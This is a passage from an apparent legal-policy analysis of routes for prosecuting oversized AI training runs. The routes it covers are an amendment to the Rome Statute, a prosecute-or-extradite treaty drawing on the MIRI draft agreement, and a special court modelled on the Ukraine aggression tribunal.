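Sponsors could try to avoid the first round by declaring, when they adopt the AI crime, that paragraph 4 governs it. The exclusion clause is in paragraph 5, so it would then not apply. Once 110 states had accepted the amendment, the crime would have the same reach as the existing ones, covering 87% of the combinations of nationality and place counted earlier. If states still exempted non-members, the figure would be 41%.

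But the amendment would add a crime to Article 5, and paragraph 5 covers "any amendment" to that article. The Kampala conference did go beyond the text of the amendment rules in 2010 by applying paragraph 5 to articles it doesn't mention, but this left each state free to accept the amendments or not. Applying paragraph 4 to an AI crime would bind up to 15 states that the text of paragraph 5 protects. A defendant from one of them would have a strong argument against the court's jurisdiction, unless that state had joined a consensus on using paragraph 4.

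Zimmermann (2012), in *Amending the amendment provisions of the Rome Statute*, made a version of this objection to the aggression amendments, on grounds of consent. If he is right, members that want a different rule must first amend Article 121 itself, which takes 110 acceptances. Passing a resolution or writing an exception into the new crime would not be enough.

Zimmermann (2016), in *Alea Iacta Est*, also had "significant doubts" that the opt-out for aggression fits Article 121(5), which protects a state that stays silent. He suggested that a government with the same doubts could announce that it did not feel bound, in a statement vague enough that judges who disagreed could treat it as an opt-out.

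Reisinger Coracini replied that under the Kampala text a state could still keep the protection by filing a declaration. That might persuade a government willing to file one. Her other argument relied on the special mandate in the old Article 5(2), which has no equivalent for AI, so Zimmermann's objection is stronger against an AI crime than it was against aggression.

### Letting the crime set its own jurisdiction

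The aggression articles contain their own rules on whom the Court can try, and articles on an AI crime could too. Narrowing the Court's reach this way is easy because no member would lose a protection it has now. States could, for example, limit the crime to chief executives or exempt state laboratories.

Widening the Court's reach is harder. A new Article 15 *quater* could give the Court jurisdiction if either the state where the training run took place or the director's home state had accepted the amendment. But if the United Kingdom were the one that had not accepted, it could argue that the new article was not in force for it and that the exclusion clause in Article 121(5) still was. To hear the case, the judges would have to apply the new article over a clause the United Kingdom had ratified.

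In *ICC's Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression*, Einarsen (2025), a law professor at the University of Bergen, proposed a neater way to draft such a rule. He would put the ordinary jurisdiction over aggression in a new second paragraph of Article 5, which would apply to each member that accepted it, under the first sentence of Article 121(5). In the first part of the article, also on Opinio Juris, he had warned that deleting the special limits from Article 15 *bis* would probably require acceptance by seven eighths of the members.

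There would likewise be a strong case for applying the opt-in rule to an AI clause in Article 5. But citing only the first sentence of Article 121(5) does not remove the second, which contains the exclusion clause. Reisinger Coracini wanted the resolution on aggression to state explicitly that the second sentence did not apply. For an AI crime, members might need to do more than include such a statement.

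#### An opt-out instead of an opt-in

Sponsors might prefer to copy the aggression opt-out, so that the AI crime applied to every member that had not filed a declaration against it. This would help the sponsors because many members take no action on amendments. Seventy have never accepted one, and only Kenya and Guatemala have opted out of aggression. An AI crime with an opt-out might therefore cover more than 100 members from the start.

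Governments that host AI developers would probably file opt-out declarations at once, so most of the extra members would have few AI companies of their own. They could still matter because a foreign company might build a data centre there. But unless Article 121 is changed, Zimmermann's objection applies directly to the plan.

If members did change the rule, they would also need a deadline for opting out. Zimmermann argued that a state must opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over aggression before the attack, and that its declaration should take effect only after some minimum period. Without that waiting period, a government could opt out one day and let a laboratory start an illegal training run the next.

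#### Reaching further into non-member states

The exclusion clause protects only a "State Party", so the amendment could reach more citizens of non-member states. Sponsors could leave out the usual understanding on non-members, or state in the amendment that the Court may try non-members' citizens for training runs in accepting states. Either step would secure the wider reach that the clause allows when read literally.

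The drafters could also widen the conduct that the crime covers. In the Myanmar investigation, the judges accepted that the Court can have jurisdiction when only part of a crime takes place on a member's territory. If the AI crime included selling access to a model trained above the limit, an American executive who ordered a run in California and offered the model to German customers would commit part of the crime in Germany. This is probably the most jurisdiction over the leading laboratories that drafting could give the Court without American consent.

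A developer could avoid the risk of prosecution under the clause by withdrawing its product from Germany, leaving German companies without a model that their competitors in non-accepting countries could still buy. The United States, which has already sanctioned the Court for pursuing non-members' citizens, would see the clause as another attempt to do so. These drawbacks make it unlikely that members would adopt the clause by consensus, and it might not get 84 votes either.

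### Making acceptance more attractive

Sponsors could keep the current rules and try to get more states to accept the amendment. The easiest way is to help governments with the paperwork. The Nuremberg Academy, which promotes international criminal law, attributed the slow ratification of the aggression amendments to procedural and political factors rather than a lack of interest. A model law and someone to draft the parliamentary papers could help small states with few treaty lawyers, but would do little to persuade a government whose objection is political.

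#### Chips and markets

Access to AI chips would be a stronger inducement. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties and denial for sales to outsiders (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A state that wanted chips would therefore have a reason to join.

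The Court's member states are badly placed to make the same offer. Scher and colleagues noted that Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them. The Netherlands has leverage because ASML has no rival, but ASML sells to chipmakers, so a Dutch export condition would affect companies in Taiwan and the United States and put little direct pressure on the British or Canadian government.

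The EU could instead use access to its market, for example by giving preferential treatment to AI services from countries that had accepted the crime. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also used trade pressure. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave their governments a reason to join.

A bloc with enough market power to persuade a government could also use that power on developers directly, by barring any model trained above the limit from its market. This would affect an American company even if the US government accepted no treaty obligation, and the EU could do it without waiting for the Court's other members. The criminal offence would still add the threat of prison, but much of the pressure on developers would come from the market rule.

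#### Acceptances that depend on one another

A government that fears putting its companies at a disadvantage might accept the amendment if its competitors did too. France might be willing to accept alongside Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not alone. Each acceptance also covers more cases when other members accept. On the strict reading of the exclusion clause, doubling the number of accepting members from 20 to 40 quadruples the combinations of nationality and place covered, from 400 to 1,600.

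France could not safely make its instrument of acceptance conditional on other states accepting too. Article 121(5) starts the one-year period when a state deposits its acceptance and has no provision for waiting for others. The UN Secretary-General might also not count a conditional document as an acceptance.

The amendment could require a minimum number of acceptances before the Court can try the crime, as the aggression amendments did with 30. Requiring acceptance by particular states would address the fear of competition more precisely, but it would give each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so the treaty is still not in force.

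A simpler method is for governments to finish their national procedures and then deposit their instruments on the same day, as the European Community and its 15 member states did with the Kyoto Protocol on 31 May 2002. Any government could still back out before that day, but none would have exposed its companies before the others. This is the most practical way to widen acceptance among the handful of members with AI industries, though it cannot bring in a state that does not want the crime at all.

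### A separate treaty on AI

States could leave the Rome Statute as it is and agree in a new treaty to punish dangerous AI development under their own laws. The treaty would not need 84 votes or 110 acceptances. Ten states could conclude it, and it could cover companies as well as individuals.

The usual model is a duty to prosecute or extradite. Under the Convention against Torture, each party must make torture a crime and establish jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory or by its nationals. If a foreign suspect is in its territory, it must extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors. States adopted the convention in December 1984, and it entered into force in June 1987. The United States and China have joined it, although neither has joined the Court.

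That duty can lead to a trial, but this can take years. Belgium asked Senegal to extradite Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, in 2005. Senegal had still not extradited or tried him in 2012, when the International Court of Justice ruled that it must prosecute him without delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

An AI treaty on this model would put executives at risk of arrest when they travel. If Germany were a party, it could arrest an American in Berlin for an illegal training run in California. If the United States had not joined, it would object that a treaty it had refused could not expose its citizens to trial for something they did at home. Including the United States would avoid that objection and give American prosecutors a duty to act themselves.

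#### What the MIRI draft requires

The MIRI draft starts with the two governments that matter most, the United States and China. They are the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement, and other states can join the coalition. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

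These provisions supply an agreed limit and someone with the power to authorise a run, both of which the AI development crime lacks. They would also give prosecutors evidence. Parties would declare their larger groups of AI chips and accept continuous monitoring of how companies use them. Parties would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

The draft has much less on punishing people. Article IX requires each party to penalise researchers and organisations that conduct restricted research, such as work on training more capable general-purpose AI. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues said penalties might need to be severe and cited the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

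That article does not cover an oversized training run as such. Article IV requires each party to ban those runs and not to permit them within its jurisdiction, but lets the party choose how. A government could comply by cancelling a company's licence without charging its chief executive. The draft does not require parties to prosecute or extradite, and it creates no court.

Enforcement mainly targets states and hardware. The Executive Council can call for sanctions or require a party to give up chips, and a last-resort clause allows cyber operations and even military strikes against facilities. But the Council decides by consensus, so it could not find that the United States or China had broken the agreement unless that country agreed. Each country would rely on its own intelligence and its ability to retaliate, as in nuclear arms control.

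A footnote suggests that parties explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth" (ASI means artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans). That would be much narrower than the test case, in which the prosecutor need not prove any such aim. Adding it to the Rome Statute would bring back the opt-in rule and the difficulty of treating a training run as an attack on civilians.

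#### Turning the draft into criminal law

Adding a prosecute-or-extradite duty to the MIRI draft would take more than one new article, because the draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. That assumption may be sensible for inspectors, but in a criminal trial the prosecution should have to prove what the accused intended.

The agreement's limits can also change quickly. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change them immediately, for up to thirty days, before the Council approved the change. A director might start a lawful run and find on the second day that it was over the limit. A criminal provision would need to apply the limit in force when the run began, or give the director time to stop.

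Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the version published in July. This is the strongest objection to the route, since a treaty without the United States and China would leave out the leading developers, much as the Court does. Still, a change of policy in those two countries would be enough to start the agreement, while the Rome Statute route would also need action by dozens of governments with little interest in AI.

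A legal argument might help persuade some states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the human right to life already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even before scientists agree how large that risk is. The argument depends on treating the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, which is disputed. Even if the argument is right, a state could meet this duty through licensing rather than criminal law.

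### A separate court

States that want an international trial could also create a new court. The closest precedent is the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. It is the first international tribunal set up to try that crime since Nuremberg and Tokyo, according to *Tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). The existing Court cannot try Russian leaders for aggression without a Security Council referral, because Russia is not a member and Article 15 *bis*(5) protects non-members.

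Changing that article looked too slow. A 2023 Just Security piece, quoted in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, predicted that wider jurisdiction over aggression would "not be achievable within a few months" or in one session of the Assembly. Two years later, the special session in New York ended without widening it.

Ukraine instead signed an agreement with the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, on 25 June 2025, and the Ukrainian parliament ratified it on 15 July, according to Ukrinform's *Committee of Ministers of Council of Europe approves agreement*. On 15 May 2026, 36 countries and the EU approved a further agreement on the committee that will run the tribunal. The Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine* lists the 36 countries, which are 34 Council members, Australia and Costa Rica.

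The tribunal is not yet working. In June, Anderson's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”* (2026) reported that the tribunal still had a "myriad of issues" to clarify. At least 16 states must complete their national procedures before practical work can begin, and Ukraine became the tenth to do so on 25 November, according to h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026).

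Ten states in just over six months is still much faster than any amendment to the Rome Statute. They include the United Kingdom, which has never accepted the Court's own aggression amendments. This is because joining the committee does not expose a government's own leaders to trial, though it requires money and causes some diplomatic trouble with Russia. States might move just as quickly to create an AI court aimed at another country's developers, but those developers would have good reason to call it selective.

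#### What an AI court could borrow

The special tribunal can work around the Rome Statute because Ukraine consents. Ukraine has the power to prosecute crimes committed on its territory, and its agreement with the Council of Europe gives an international tribunal a basis for doing so without Russia's consent.

For an AI development crime, the state where the conduct takes place would usually be the United States or China. If Germany, Portugal and ten other countries founded a court, they could let it try the kinds of cases their own courts can try. It could try the British director in Frankfurt, whom the exclusion clause protects at the ICC, and an American who directed a run in Portugal. It could also convict companies. But the founders could not give it ordinary territorial jurisdiction over a run in California.

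The states founding a special court might claim jurisdiction if a model trained outside Europe caused damage in Europe. A country that had suffered an AI disaster would have the strongest political case for such a court, as Ukraine did after Russia invaded. But aggression was already an international crime at the time of the invasion. If the founders waited for a disaster before making the training run a crime, the defendants could object that their conduct was legal when they did it. States would need to agree on the offence in advance, even if they built the court later.

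The founders would also have to pay for judges and prosecutors, arrange arrests with other states and decide where convicts would serve their sentences. National courts could try most of the same people for less money. A new court would be most useful if the founders did not trust one another to prosecute their own companies.

### The existing Court as a model

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (February 2025), Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, argued that anyone designing a system to enforce a moratorium should study the Court, though not necessarily give it the job. Pearce pointed out that AI proposals usually draw on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which deal mainly with states. But private companies and researchers do most AI development, and the Court is the leading international system for enforcing obligations on anyone other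 than a state.

He recommended three parts of it:

- Complementarity, the rule that makes the Court a last resort. This would save an AI treaty from having to invent its own division of work.
- The duties to cooperate in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which cover arrests and evidence. An illegal run could involve a company, its staff and its data centre in three different countries.
- The Court's political history, as a warning about disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

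Pearce acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison. The Court tries people, while the main offenders under an AI treaty would be companies. Many would also consider genocide far worse than exceeding a limit on AI development. He thought it "improbable" that states would agree to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court.

His advice on cooperation is the easiest to follow, because states could copy much of Part 9 into a treaty that relies on national courts. Complementarity is harder to borrow, because it puts pressure on a government only if another court can take the case when its own prosecutors do nothing. The MIRI draft has no such court, so complementarity would amount to little more than trusting each state to prosecute. The United States would be unlikely to accept the addition of such a court.

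The Court's history is another reason for caution. For years, critics accused it of concentrating on Africa while powerful countries escaped scrutiny. An AI crime under the opt-in rule could start the same way, with a French or Portuguese defendant on trial and the much larger American and Chinese developers beyond the Court's reach.

The argument for using the existing Court is that it already has judges, a prosecutor, a detention centre and 125 member states that have a general duty to cooperate with it. Sponsors would not have to repeat the years of negotiation behind the Ukraine tribunal. A conviction by the Court would also carry a stigma that convictions by a new AI court would take years to acquire.

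Those advantages depend on which states accept the crime. The general duty to cooperate may not cover the crime in states that have not accepted it, and the judges could not hear the cases that matter most. An AI crime would also create another dispute with the United States, when an existing one already threatens the Court's survival. If the Court lost members or banking services over the new dispute, victims of the four crimes it can already try would be harmed too.

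Pearce's approach is therefore the better starting point for the leading developers, but an amendment could still let the International Criminal Court step in when a state that had accepted it failed to prosecute. States could use the same definition in both. The AI treaty would set the limit, and the Rome Statute would provide the court for governments willing to use it. The United States might well refuse to join a treaty that didn't rule out adding the crime to the Rome Statute.
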